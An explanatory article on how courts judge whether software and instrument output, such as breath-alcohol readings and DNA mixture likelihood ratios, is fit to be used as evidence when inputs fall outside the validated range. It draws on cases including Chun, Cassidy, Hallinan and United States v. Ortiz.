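# AI decision aids that tell institutions when their output is unfit as evidence

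## What makes a machine's output fit to be used as evidence

Courts, police forces and disciplinary bodies act on software results such as breath-alcohol readings, statistics about whose DNA is on a gun, names that a face-recognition system offers for a photograph, and verdicts on whether a chatbot wrote a student's essay. Developers and laboratories test such tools before anyone relies on them, and their test results are a major reason institutions consider the tools sound. But if a tool was right 99 times in 100 in its tests and an analyst then gives it an input unlike any of those tested, its answer may not be 99% likely to be right.

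A tool's 99 per cent accuracy in tests cannot settle whether it is reliable on blurred photographs. Suppose the tests used 1,000 sharp photographs of faces and the tool got 990 of them right. It would have got the same score whether it is right about blurred photographs always, half the time or never. Including a few blurred photographs would hardly help. If 20 of the 1,000 were blurred, and the tool got 10 of those wrong and everything else right, it would still score 99 per cent despite failing on half the blurred ones. Somebody may have good grounds for thinking that the tool copes with blur, such as knowledge of how it works, but the conclusion then rests on those grounds, which need evidence of their own.

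The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter of the science manual written for American federal judges, describes a 2021 appeal over STRmix, a program that assesses whether a person's DNA is part of a mixture from several people. The appeal court accepted the program partly because it had correctly excluded non-contributors 99.1 per cent of the time in tests, a rate that applies to mixtures like those tested.

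### What the tests measure

A *validation study* tests a tool on samples whose true answers the testers know, chosen to resemble the cases in which people will use it. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a White House panel that reviewed forensic science in 2016, set out the requirements for a good validation study. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) summarises them: the samples must represent real casework, there must be enough of them, the testing must be blind, and nobody may change the protocol midway.

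The study yields at least two *error rates*, each the share of a set of results that were wrong. Suppose the tool is tested on 1,000 pairs of face photographs, 500 showing the same person and 500 showing different people. If it declares a match in 5 of the different-person pairs, its false-match rate is 1 per cent. If it misses 40 of the same-person pairs, its missed-match rate is 8 per cent. The pooled error rate is 4.5 per cent, which is of little use to a defendant who wants to know how often the tool wrongly matches photographs of different people.

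Suppose the tool gave no answer on 250 of the 500 different-person pairs. PCAST would leave those out of the count, which turns 5 errors in 500 into 5 in 250, or 1 in 50. Counting each refusal as a success would make the answers the tool does give look safer than they are. PCAST would also have the expert report the upper end of a confidence interval, since a study of limited size can understate the error rate by chance. With 5 errors in 250, a 95 per cent upper limit is about 4 per cent. The panel advised that an expert whose method has a false-positive rate of 1 in 50 should not imply that it is more accurate.

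The National District Attorneys Association, which represents prosecutors, argued that methods based on an examiner's experience do not need such studies. PCAST replied that none of its critics had named another way to establish that a subjective method works. The Justice Department later called PCAST's criteria too narrow. The prosecutors' argument is weaker still for software, because a program has no professional experience.

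The *validated range* is the set of input types on which someone has measured the tool's accuracy. If a laboratory has tested its DNA software on mixtures of two, three, four and five people, a six-person mixture is an *out-of-range input*, and the measured error rate does not apply to it. A five-person mixture may also be out of range if it contains only a trace of DNA. *Probabilistic Genotyping Systems for Low-Quality and Mixture Forensic Samples*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, therefore calls for validation specific to the sample's quality and complexity. Laboratories also run internal validation, which checks that a method works with their own equipment, protocols and staff, so two laboratories with the same software can have different ranges. A validation study can find the limits of a range only for the properties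 it varied. If no one varied camera angle, for example, the study cannot show where camera angle starts to affect accuracy.

### Scores and ratios

Many tools give a number instead of a yes or no, and the number is easy to misread. A *similarity score* is an algorithm's measure of how alike two items are. A score of 0.92 for two photographs does not mean there is a 92 per cent chance that they show the same person. Interpreting the score requires knowing how often same-person pairs and different-person pairs score that high. Suppose 90 in 100 same-person pairs score 0.92 or more, and 1 in 1,000 different-person pairs do. Scores that high are then 900 times as common among same-person pairs, but a search of a database of a million strangers would still return about 1,000 people with such scores.

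The 900 is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if one proposition is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

LR = P(evidence | same person) / P(evidence | different people) = 0.9 / 0.001 = 900

Now suppose the photographs are blurred, and blur makes strangers look more alike, so that 1 in 20 different-person pairs reaches 0.92, compared with 60 in 100 same-person pairs. The ratio drops to 0.6 / 0.05 = 12. The operator still sees 0.92 on the screen and cannot tell from the score that its value as evidence has fallen by a factor of 75. Finding the new ratio would take a study of blurred pairs.

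DNA mixture programs report a likelihood ratio directly. One proposition is that the suspect contributed to the mixture, the other that the suspect did not. The Federal Judicial Center warns that the result is not a probability of guilt or innocence, and a small example shows why. Suppose the evidence is certain to appear if the suspect contributed and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing if not, a likelihood ratio of 1,000. If any of 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, then about 10 of the other 9,999 would fit the evidence too, and the suspect is one of roughly 11 candidates. In odds:

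prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

1/9,999 × 1,000 ≈ 1/10

That is a probability of about 9 per cent. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to 10 people, the same ratio would give odds of 1/9 × 1,000, or a probability of slightly over 99 per cent. The software supplies only the ratio, and the prior odds come from the rest of the case. Even near-certainty that a person contributed DNA does not establish guilt, since they can leave DNA on an object without committing a crime with it.

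### How American courts screen expert evidence

For most of the twentieth century, American judges relied on the scientific community when deciding whether to admit evidence from new techniques. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, upheld a trial judge's refusal to hear an expert on a blood-pressure lie detector, which the defence had offered to show that a man accused of murder was telling the truth. The appeal court held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that this one had not. A judge could apply that test largely by counting the experts who accepted the technique. Singh and Devi (2026) point out in *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* that some states still use it. Because the test concerns the technique in general, judges can easily overlook whether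 the sample in the current case resembles the ones that earned the technique its acceptance.

The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal trials in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a suit over birth defects that two families blamed on an anti-nausea drug. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, made the trial judge responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable as well as relevant, and offered a flexible list of things to consider:

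- whether anyone can test the technique, and has
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control its operation
- whether the field generally accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that this would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The most useful part of the opinion for out-of-range inputs is probably its remark about "fit", that validity for one purpose is not automatically validity for another. Knowledge of the moon's phases can help prove that a night was dark but not, without further support, that a person was likely to behave irrationally under a full moon.

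In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs, relying partly on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The US Supreme Court held that the trial judge could refuse the testimony because the "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion was too wide. Experts may extrapolate from data, but they must justify doing so with more than their own authority.

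These decisions now stand behind Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), a qualified expert may testify only if the side offering the testimony shows the judge that four things are more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on enough facts or data;
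- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the facts of the case.

An out-of-range input fails under part (d). An analyst can use a respected program and follow the manual exactly, yet have no measured accuracy for the sample being tested. The National Academies guide gives the example of a well-qualified fingerprint examiner who applies a sound method to a print more smudged or incomplete than any in the accuracy studies. The method "might not be reliably applied" there, even by a careful examiner. The line between (c) and (d) is less clear than the rule suggests, because the same guide defines a sound method as one that gives accurate results on materials like those in the case, so the smudged print could fail (c) as well. In practice (d) is easier to argue, because the defence need not attack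 a method that other courts have approved. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024), for example, a U.S. District Court excluded a DNA result because prosecutors had not shown that the software had been validated to analyse that kind of mixture.

Approval in an earlier case is therefore a weaker reason to accept a machine's output than it seems. Baker and Hobart (2025) similarly argue in *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* that, for AI systems in general, judges must examine the system and its actual use instead of simply relying on precedent, because each system receives different inputs in the field.

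The 2023 amendment sharpened part (d), and its drafters had forensic science in mind. Daniel Capra, who served as the rules committee's reporter, recalls in Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, a co-chair of the PCAST project, once asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule to justify a long note on forensic reliability. It could not, because notes may only explain real changes to the text. When the text did change, the accompanying note singled out forensic experts. Under that note, judges should obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible and keep each opinion within what the method can support.

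Neither the rule nor the note defines how much an input must differ from the tested samples to fall outside those bounds. Every crime-scene sample differs from a laboratory sample in some respect, and under the note, judges should also not "nitpick". Part (d) should have the most effect where the limit of the range is a number, such as five contributors, and the least where the range is a phrase like "good-quality images".

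### Admissibility and weight

*Admissibility* is whether a court allows evidence to be considered at all, and *weight* is how much importance the judge or jury then gives it. Before 2023, many federal courts treated doubts about how an expert had applied a method as a matter of weight and left them to the jury. The committee calls those rulings incorrect in its notes in the U.S. Code, because the judge must first find it more likely than not that the expert applied the method reliably. The judge does not have to find the opinion correct. Once the judge has found reliable application, remaining criticisms go to weight, including that the expert has not read every study on the subject.

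If the range is a question of admissibility, a judge can hold a hearing with experts on both sides, but if it is a question of weight, jurors have to learn about the problem from cross-examination. Blackmun thought well of juries and regarded cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instructions as the proper means of attacking "shaky but admissible evidence". The 2023 committee was more doubtful, noting that jurors may lack the knowledge to tell when a conclusion goes beyond what its method supports. Either way, somebody has to notice that the input was out of range. A judge need not make any finding under Rule 702 unless a party objects, and a defence lawyer who does not know about the problem has no reason to object.

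The rule has limited reach. It governs expert witnesses, and a separate proposal, Rule 707, covers machine output offered without one. A detective who uses a face match as an *investigative lead* (information that may direct an inquiry but does not prove identity) does so long before a judge sees the match. A university misconduct panel does not apply the federal rules.

### Four steps at which a warning can fail

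For a decision-maker to learn that a result is out of range, four things have to go right, and any of them can go wrong:

1. **Finding the limits.** Nobody measured where the tool stops working, so there is no boundary to warn about.
2. **Recognising the input.** The limits are on record, but neither the tool nor its operator identifies this input as lying beyond them. DNA mixture software, according to the Federal Judicial Center, "will always report a result", whatever the quality of the sample.
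3. **Reporting it.** The tool or the analyst detects the problem, and the report that reaches the court or the detective omits it. A *flag*, a notice attached to the particular result, would carry the warning across. So would *abstention*, in which the tool refuses to give a result.
4. **Acting on it.** The warning is on the page and the reader ignores it, or does not understand what it means for the case.

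The warning gets lost at different steps in this four-step chain for breath testers, DNA mixture software, face recognition and detectors of AI-made material, so the remedies differ too. More testing fixes the first step but does nothing for the fourth, and requiring laboratories to disclose every flag achieves little if the software never raises one.

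## Breath-alcohol testers that refuse to report a result

An evidential breath tester sometimes gives no result, whereas DNA mixture software always gives one. Police use these testers at the station to measure the alcohol in an arrested driver's breath. In New Jersey and Massachusetts, a driver can be convicted on the reading alone, because driving with a blood-alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent or more is itself an offence. The machine contains no AI. It runs a fixed series of checks, and if one fails, it prints the reason instead of a number. Prosecutors then have no reading to rely on, even if nobody understands the warning.

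The New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008) describes in detail the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by the German company Dräger (American courts write Draeger). The device measures each breath twice, so two breaths give four readings. First it passes infrared light through the sample and measures how much the alcohol absorbs. Then it draws a little of the same breath into a fuel cell, where the alcohol reacts and produces an electric current.

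### A test from start to finish

1. The operator watches the driver for twenty minutes, so that any alcohol left in the mouth can clear. The software will not start sooner. If the driver swallows something or brings something up, the twenty minutes begin again.
2. The machine samples the room air for chemicals that could disturb the measurement, a step known as a blank check.
3. It heats a solution of known strength and measures the vapour. The reading should be 0.100, and the test cannot go ahead unless it falls between 0.095 and 0.105.
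4. After another blank check, the driver blows until the machine signals that the breath was long and deep enough.
5. The machine flushes itself with room air, locks for two minutes and takes a second breath. If the two breaths disagree too much, it asks for a third.
6. It measures the known solution again and ends with a last blank check.

If all goes well, the machine reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops the third decimal, so that 0.089 becomes 0.08. Both choices favour the driver. These are the limits New Jersey has applied since the 2008 decision:

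| Problem | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of the known solution | Outside 0.095–0.105 | The test stops |
| Too little breath | Under 1.5 litres, 4.5 seconds or 2.5 litres a minute | The machine rejects the breath |
| Breath not yet from deep in the lungs | Alcohol still changing by more than 1 per cent in a quarter of a second | The machine rejects the breath |
| Breaths that disagree | Any reading more than 0.005 from the mean, or more than 5 per cent of the mean if that is larger | The machine asks for a third breath |

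Other states choose other limits. The Washington State Patrol, which uses the newer Alcotest 9510, requires five seconds at 4 litres a minute.

Alcohol in the mouth distorts how the alcohol concentration changes over a breath. According to Dräger's manual, the 9510 cancels the test as soon as it detects that pattern. But the pattern is not conclusive, so the twenty-minute wait is still needed. The State Bar of Michigan warns lawyers that breath plots from a rival machine, the Intoxilyzer 9000, cannot establish whether mouth alcohol was present.

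Comparing the infrared and fuel-cell readings can reveal interfering substances. Acetone, for example, might disturb the infrared reading, but the fuel cell reacts specifically to alcohol, so the two readings would differ. The Washington State Patrol's *Draeger Transition Training* (2014) calls it "virtually impossible" for such a substance to influence the result. The Patrol's *Draeger for Legal Professionals* (2017) explains that an older machine, the DataMaster, has an antenna to detect radio interference, whereas the 9510 has a shielded sample chamber. The shield blocks interference but cannot report it if the shielding fails.

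### Why the machine can check itself

A breath-alcohol tester can detect when to withhold a result because it measures only one thing. Scientists know how alcohol absorbs infrared light and how it reacts in a fuel cell. A laboratory can also make a solution of known strength for the machine to measure minutes before and after it tests the driver. The possible faults are few enough for Dräger to list them in the manual, from an expired calibration to a broken heater. Photographs can differ in far more ways from those used to test the software that analyzes them, so that software needs statistical methods to detect an unfamiliar one. The first published version of Rule 707 also exempted simple instruments.

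Someone still has to test whether the checks work. The Oklahoma Board of Tests' *Evaluation of evidential breath alcohol testing instruments* compared machines before the state chose a new one. It covered both their accuracy and their detection of interfering substances, alcohol in the surrounding air and readings beyond the measurable range.

The checks also cannot catch errors from anything the machine does not measure. The machine converts breath alcohol to blood alcohol by assuming that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath, but this ratio varies between people. A driver with a lower ratio can give two deep, closely matching breaths and pass every check with a reading that is too high. The New Jersey Supreme Court accepted the 2,100 ratio because it understates blood alcohol for the vast majority of people.

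Breath temperature raised a similar problem. The machine's calculation is based on breath at 34 degrees Celsius, and Alabama adds a sensor and cuts the result by 6.58 per cent for each degree above that. The retired judge who heard the evidence in New Jersey, known as the special master, wanted the sensor too. The court refused because it found little evidence that warm breath produced wrong results in practice and thought the sensors would be a heavy burden to maintain. It calculated that a driver at 0.07 would need a temperature 2.5 degrees above normal to read over 0.08. That reasoning is reasonable for most drivers, but it depends on how people's temperatures vary, and without a sensor the machine cannot check whether it holds for the person being tested.

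Rejecting a breath sample can also harm the driver. A driver who fails to blow hard enough may face a charge of refusing the test, which carries its own severe penalties. Evidence before the court showed that many women over sixty cannot produce the required 1.5 litres of breath. In a German study, women in their sixties averaged 1.4 litres and women over eighty averaged 1.2. The court lowered the minimum to 1.2 litres for women over sixty. It also barred prosecutors from using earlier low-volume errors as evidence that such a woman had refused the test, unless she had managed 1.5 litres on another attempt.

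### What the review of the Alcotest's code found

Twenty drivers brought the New Jersey challenge, and more than 10,000 other cases waited for the outcome. Dräger at first refused to disclose its source code, so experts could only do "black box" testing, which means giving the machine samples of known strength and checking whether it reads them correctly. The court saw considerable merit in this method, but after Dräger joined the case, the court sent it back so that experts could examine the code.

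The program had one known error that could change a result. It had space for four readings, but a third breath brought the total to six. When that happened, the program overwrote the second fuel-cell reading, and if that was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead. If the lost reading was 0.079 and the next lowest was 0.081, and all the readings were close enough to count, the printout would show 0.08 instead of 0.07. The individual readings still printed correctly, so a lawyer who knew the formula could find the mistake. Black-box testing could easily miss it, because steady laboratory samples would seldom trigger a third test.

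The review also uncovered a correction for ageing fuel cells, which react more slowly and read low. When the control test shows this ageing, the software raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The code reviewers had missed the correction, and a Dräger programmer revealed it near the end of his testimony. The court found it scientifically sound, but it weakens the comparison between the two methods. If both breaths read 0.100 by infrared and 0.088 by fuel cell, the mean is 0.094, every reading is 0.006 away from it, and the test fails. If the software raises the fuel-cell readings to 0.091, the mean becomes 0.0955, all four readings pass, and the machine reports 0.09. That is fair if an old fuel cell caused the whole gap, but if an interfering substance caused part of it, the correction has hidden a sign of that substance.

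The defence expert alleged thousands of further programming errors, most of which the court regarded as matters of style. But the court did object that someone had switched off the feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. The experts, however, mostly expected such an error to freeze the machine rather than produce a false number.

The tolerance between breaths, which was set deliberately, was probably a more serious problem. New Jersey had long required two results to agree within 0.01. A trial court then misstated that rule, doubling the permitted difference. Thomas Brettell, who ran the State's forensic laboratory, knew the arithmetic was wrong, but the State had Dräger reprogram the machine to match the court's version. The change was partly meant to answer criticism that the machine required a third breath too often, and third tests almost disappeared afterward.

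In the court's example, a driver's first breath gives readings of 0.089 and 0.080, and the second gives 0.091 and 0.084. The mean is 0.086, so the proper range is 0.081 to 0.091, and the 0.080 reading falls outside it. The doubled tolerance widened the range to 0.076 to 0.096, so the machine would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08, enough for a conviction. In pending cases, the court threw out two-breath results that failed the narrower test.

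It found the Alcotest reliable on condition that the State had the software changed. The new version had to:

- apply the narrower tolerance and the lower volume for women over sixty
- correct the overwriting error and restore the catastrophic-error shutdown
- print the control readings as they stood before the fuel-cell correction
- state why a test gave no result, and which software version was running
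- allow only the manufacturer to alter the code

The State also had to recalibrate every machine twice a year instead of once, keep a central database of results, and give detailed notice of future software changes.

Prosecutors must now give the defence twelve documents. These cover the machine's calibration records and accuracy certificate, and the solutions, simulators, temperature probes and thermometer used to produce them. Prosecutors must also put three of the documents into evidence: the latest calibration report, the report on the latest change of control solution, and the certificate for the solution used in the driver's own control test. The operator must be available to testify.

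The required documents help only if someone checks them. In *State v. Kuropchak*, prosecutors offered a certificate for the wrong batch of solution, and the defence did not object. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that the trial judge should not have admitted the breath results without the required documents. Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013) reports that, five years after issuing the software order, the court was due to hear argument on whether the State had built the database and modified the machines. The State's purchase contract also limited its ability to investigate for itself by prohibiting reverse engineering, according to *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test* (2010), a critique from Seton Hall's law school.

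### The skipped thermometer check

A breath tester measures a driver's breath against a reference and cannot detect an error in that reference. Technicians calibrate the Alcotest with vapour from heated alcohol solutions, and the strength of the vapour depends on the temperature. New Jersey's procedure therefore required technicians to confirm that each solution was within 0.2°C of 34°C, using a separate thermometer traceable to the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a state police sergeant, with skipping this step and certifying that he had done it. The machines he had calibrated had been used to test 20,667 people.

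In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered whether those results were admissible. The State argued that the machine had so many other safeguards that ten things would have to fail at once, and pointed out that no other state using the Alcotest required this thermometer. A special master found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. Dräger supplied and calibrated both remaining temperature probes, and their margin of error was unknown. Brettell, who wrote the procedure, testified that he had included an outside thermometer because he feared this kind of shared bias. The court unanimously ruled the results inadmissible.

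An expert told the special master that an error of one degree could shift a reading by 7 per cent, Courthouse News Service reports. If the solution was half a degree too cool during calibration and the probes missed it, the machine would read about 3.5 per cent high. An accurate control solution would then read 0.1035, inside the limit of 0.105, and a driver at 0.078 would read 0.08.

More than 13,000 of the affected cases had ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order of the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019). The State had difficulty notifying those drivers. Thomas Zingis, facing sentence for a second offence, argued that the State had not shown that his 2012 conviction was unaffected. Prosecutors replied that he could not be affected because he had never received a notice. In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted findings that the State had not identified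 everyone affected or fully notified those it should have. Prosecutors who want a heavier sentence based on a conviction from the Dennis years must now first check which machine produced the earlier result and give the defendant what they find.

### Failed calibrations in Massachusetts

Massachusetts introduced the Alcotest 9510 in 2011, and the State Police Office of Alcohol Testing certified each machine every year. The office had no written certification procedure until September 2014. If a machine failed, staff set it aside and tried again later, sending it for repair only if it failed a second time.

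About 600 defendants challenged the results, and a judge ordered the office to produce all its certification worksheets. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023), the office handed over 1,976 worksheets, eleven of which recorded a failure, and intentionally withheld another 432 that all recorded failures. The defence therefore saw a failure on about 0.6 per cent of the worksheets it received. Including the withheld worksheets, 443 out of 2,408 recorded a failure, or about 18 per cent.

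The head of the office considered the failures irrelevant because no driver had used a machine until it passed. But a machine that fails, sits idle and then passes may be unstable, and a judge deciding whether to trust a yearly certification would want to know how often that happened. The judge ruled in February 2017 on an incomplete record. He found that the 9510 could produce reliable results, and presumed results unreliable only if they came from before the written procedure. The withheld worksheets began to surface that August. A driver's lawyer could not have learned of them from the machine. By contrast, the Alaska Department of Public Safety (2023) has put online a calibration record marked "rejected" for one of its DataMasters.

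In *Hallinan* the court held that the office had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. Anyone convicted after a 9510 test between 1 June 2011 and 18 April 2019 no longer has to prove serious government misconduct when seeking a new trial, and prosecutors cannot use the breath result at that trial. The court declined to dismiss the cases because other evidence can prove drunk driving. Drivers who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have pleaded guilty had they known of the misconduct. Lindsay Hallinan met that standard. Her breath result was 0.23, nearly three times the limit, and her lawyer had told her that it made the case unwinnable.

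Other defendants' challenges have failed. In *Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy* (2024), the Massachusetts Appeals Court was not persuaded that the defendant would have chosen differently. The Massachusetts Appeals Court (2025) also upheld the conviction of a man who had crashed his car, slurred his speech and failed two sobriety tests. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2025) covers a case in which an appeals panel required an evidentiary hearing before a driver could withdraw his plea, even though the trooper who gave him the breath test had been disciplined by the State Police for fraudulent overtime claims.

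## DNA mixture software used beyond the mixtures it was tested on

A breath tester checks each sample automatically, but a laboratory analyst has to check whether a DNA mixture is suitable for the software. Most laboratories limit how many people's DNA a mixture may contain, and refuse to run the software on anything above the limit. Even though the limit is a number, it is hard to apply because nobody can see how many people contributed to a stain. The analyst has to estimate the number from the same chart that the software will analyse, and the estimates are worst for mixtures above the limit.

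### From peaks to a likelihood ratio

Forensic laboratories look at about twenty places in human DNA that vary greatly between people. Each place is a *locus*, and its different versions are *alleles*, which analysts label with numbers. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent, so a person has two different alleles at a locus, or only one if both parents passed on the same version. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and runs it through a machine that draws a peak for each allele it detects, with a taller peak when there is more DNA.

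One person's DNA appears on a chart as one or two peaks at each locus. A swab from a gun that several people have held produces a chart with everyone's peaks, and the chart does not show which peaks came from the same person. *Probabilistic genotyping* software considers the possible ways of dividing the peaks among the contributors. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (Gill, Benschop and colleagues, 2021) describes how the method developed. Early methods treated each division as either possible or impossible. Later programs allowed for the chance that an allele had failed to show up, and current ones such as STRmix also use peak heights.

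Suppose a two-person mixture has four peaks at one locus, with tall peaks for alleles 12 and 14 and short peaks for 15 and 17. A person's two alleles usually give peaks of similar height, so the software gives most weight to the explanation that one person has 12 and 14 and the other has 15 and 17. For simplicity, this example gives no weight to any other explanation and assumes the suspect has 15 and 17. If the suspect left the smaller share of the DNA, the probability that the short peaks are 15 and 17 is 1. If a stranger left it, the probability is the share of the population with that pair. Where each allele has a frequency of 10 per cent, that share is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.02 = 50. The software multiplies the ratios from separate loci, so five loci like this one would give a ratio of about 312 million.

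In real samples several explanations have some weight, and the software adds them up:

LR = (Σ P(peaks | Sⱼ) × P(Sⱼ | suspect contributed)) / (Σ P(peaks | Sⱼ) × P(Sⱼ | suspect did not))

Each Sⱼ is one possible set of *genotypes*, with one genotype (a person's pair of alleles) for each contributor to the mixture. The number of contributors therefore determines which explanations the software considers, and in most programs the analyst has to enter that number.

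### Counting the people in a mixture

The basic way to count contributors is to find the locus with the most alleles, halve that number and round up. Nine alleles at one locus, for example, mean at least five people. This method gives only a minimum, and three things can distort it.

People often share alleles. If two contributors both have allele 14, the chart shows a single peak for both, and the more people there are in a mixture, the more their alleles overlap. Alleles can also drop out, meaning the machine fails to detect them because someone left too little DNA. Both effects can make a mixture appear to have fewer contributors than it does. Stutter can have the opposite effect. The copying process sometimes slips and produces a small false peak beside a real one, which an analyst may mistake for another person's allele. Analysts know from tests how large stutter peaks usually are, and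 they use peak heights to spot shared alleles. But a small peak in a stutter position might still be a real allele from someone who left very little DNA.

In 2015, a group led by the forensic scientist Michael Coble simulated DNA mixtures to measure the effect of allele sharing alone. According to *United States v. Ortiz*, 86 per cent of the six-person mixtures had few enough alleles to be mistaken for mixtures from five or fewer people. Dan Krane, the defence expert in that case, said the risk of undercounting contributors was greater for African Americans and Hispanics.

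The simulation ignored peak heights, so it may have overstated the problem for a skilled analyst. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018), in *Internal validation of STRmix™*, call it a worst case for that reason. They collected 2,825 mixtures of known composition from 31 laboratories, along with the number of contributors each laboratory's analysts had assigned. The analysts did much better than the simulation on five-person mixtures, but still counted the contributors correctly in only 36 per cent of them. They undercounted every six-person mixture. Orrick (2019) records in *United States v. Williams* that the Serological Research Institute, a forensic laboratory, undercounted every five-person mixture when it tested its own counting.

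| Test | Five-person mixtures | Six-person mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Bright and colleagues, 31 laboratories | 64% of 182 undercounted | All 65 undercounted |
| San Diego police laboratory, 2016 | 45% miscounted | None in the test |
| Serological Research Institute | All undercounted | None in the test |
| Coble simulation, allele counts only | – | 86% look like five or fewer |

A single laboratory supplied all 65 six-person mixtures, so other laboratories might do better. Bright and colleagues also question whether some of these errors matter, because many of the uncounted people had left so little DNA that they barely affected the peaks. That is a reasonable question about the software, but it is less helpful to a laboratory whose limit is based on the number of people in a mixture.

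In *Variation in Assessments of Suitability and Number of Contributors for DNA Mixtures*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2023) gave charts of 29 mixtures to 134 analysts at 67 laboratories. The court in *Ortiz* cited the study as showing that 5 per cent of analysts correctly identified the five-person mixtures and none gave the exact number for the six-person one. Those figures make the analysts look worse than they were, because most laboratories rejected these mixtures as unsuitable, usually for having too many contributors, which is the correct response for a laboratory with a limit of four contributors.

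For a better measure of whether limits work, Hicklin and colleagues compared each mixture's true make-up in the same study with the laboratory's own rules on the maximum number of people and the minimum amount of DNA. Laboratories accepted 19 per cent of the mixtures they should have refused under their own rules, often because they had undercounted the people in them. Some undercounts were mistakes, but more came from vague answers. For example, a laboratory with a limit of four might record a five-person mixture as "at least four" and carry on.

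Asking a colleague to repeat the count is a limited check, because people trained in the same procedures tend to make the same mistakes on the same samples. In the study, 21 per cent of all counts were wrong. When one analyst had miscounted a mixture, an analyst at another laboratory also miscounted it 31 per cent of the time, and one at the same laboratory did so 64 per cent of the time.

Laboratories also disagree about where to set the limit. In the policy survey from the same project, *DNAmix 2021*, 50 of 86 laboratories had a limit of four contributors, 12 had three, 12 had five and 8 had none. Partly as a result, two laboratories with the same mixture agreed only 66 per cent of the time on whether it was suitable. Of the 86 laboratories, 46 allow analysts to change the number of contributors after seeing the statistics, which makes the count a weak safeguard if a different number would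 bring the sample within the limit.

### A count of five in San Diego

In January 2020, San Diego police stopped a car and found a handgun. Francisco Ortiz was riding with the driver, her mother and a friend of her mother. Federal prosecutors charged Ortiz with possessing the gun as a felon. The police laboratory had used STRmix to analyze DNA from a swab of the gun, and reported that the DNA was 542 million times more likely if Ortiz had contributed to it than if he had not.

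The laboratory used STRmix only on mixtures of DNA from up to five people. Before 2016 the limit was four, because a fifth contributor created so many possible combinations that the computer crashed. The laboratory had never tried to validate STRmix on six-person mixtures, and under its technical manual analysts had to treat them as unsuitable for comparison. Whether the sample was suitable therefore depended on whether the analyst, Adam Dutra, was right to count five contributors.

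Krane thought there were at least six contributors, because several loci showed twelve peaks. Dutra attributed one of those peaks to stutter and another to "pull-up", in which the signal from one coloured dye leaks into the reading for another. That left ten peaks, enough for five people. If just one of the two had been real, eleven peaks would have meant six people, and the laboratory's rules would have stopped the analysis. Dutra stood by five as the best estimate, but testified, "I can't say for certain it's not a six-person mixture."

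Judge Gonzalo Curiel found other signs in *United States v. Ortiz* that the count was too low. The swab had yielded only 450 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, less than the recommended 500. Dutra had run the sample through the machine three times, using up about 15 per cent of the DNA each time, and counted the contributors from the third run. Some alleles could easily have dropped out by then.

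The mother and daughter in the car were a bigger problem. They share at least one allele at every locus, so five people including them can show at most nine different alleles at a locus. If both women's DNA was on the gun, even Dutra's ten peaks required a sixth person. There was no proof that both had touched it, but the analysis assumed that the contributors were unrelated, and no one had told Dutra who was in the car. Laboratories have good reason to keep case details from analysts, who may otherwise lean towards the police theory. But someone could have told Dutra about the relationship without mentioning the evidence against Ortiz.

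Curiel excluded the result under Rules 702 and 403. Under Rule 702, the government had not shown that the laboratory had validated the software on the kind of mixture analysed in this case. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value. Neither expert had taken the mother and daughter into account, so jurors would have had to guess what difference they made. Curiel also doubted that jurors who decided there were six contributors could put a number like 542 million out of their minds. By that reasoning, a warning in court about the number of contributors would have come too late to help.

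### A count that fell from five to four

Five years earlier, Judge William Orrick had handled a similar dispute over a different program in *United States v. Williams*. Prosecutors accused Reginald Elmore of shooting two men in a rental car in 2008. Gary Harmor of the Serological Research Institute tested the car's right rear door handle and reported in 2012 that the DNA came from at least five people. Elmore could have been one of them, as could about four in seven people.

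In 2018 prosecutors asked for another test. By then the institute had a program called Bullet, which it had validated on mixtures of up to four people. Harmor's colleague Phillip Hopper did not know about the earlier count of five. Hopper found no more than seven alleles at any locus, entered four contributors, and got a likelihood ratio of 270,000, which counts as "very strong" support on the institute's scale. After Elmore challenged the result, Harmor withdrew the earlier count, had no notes explaining it, and guessed that it had been a mistake, which a technical reviewer must also have missed.

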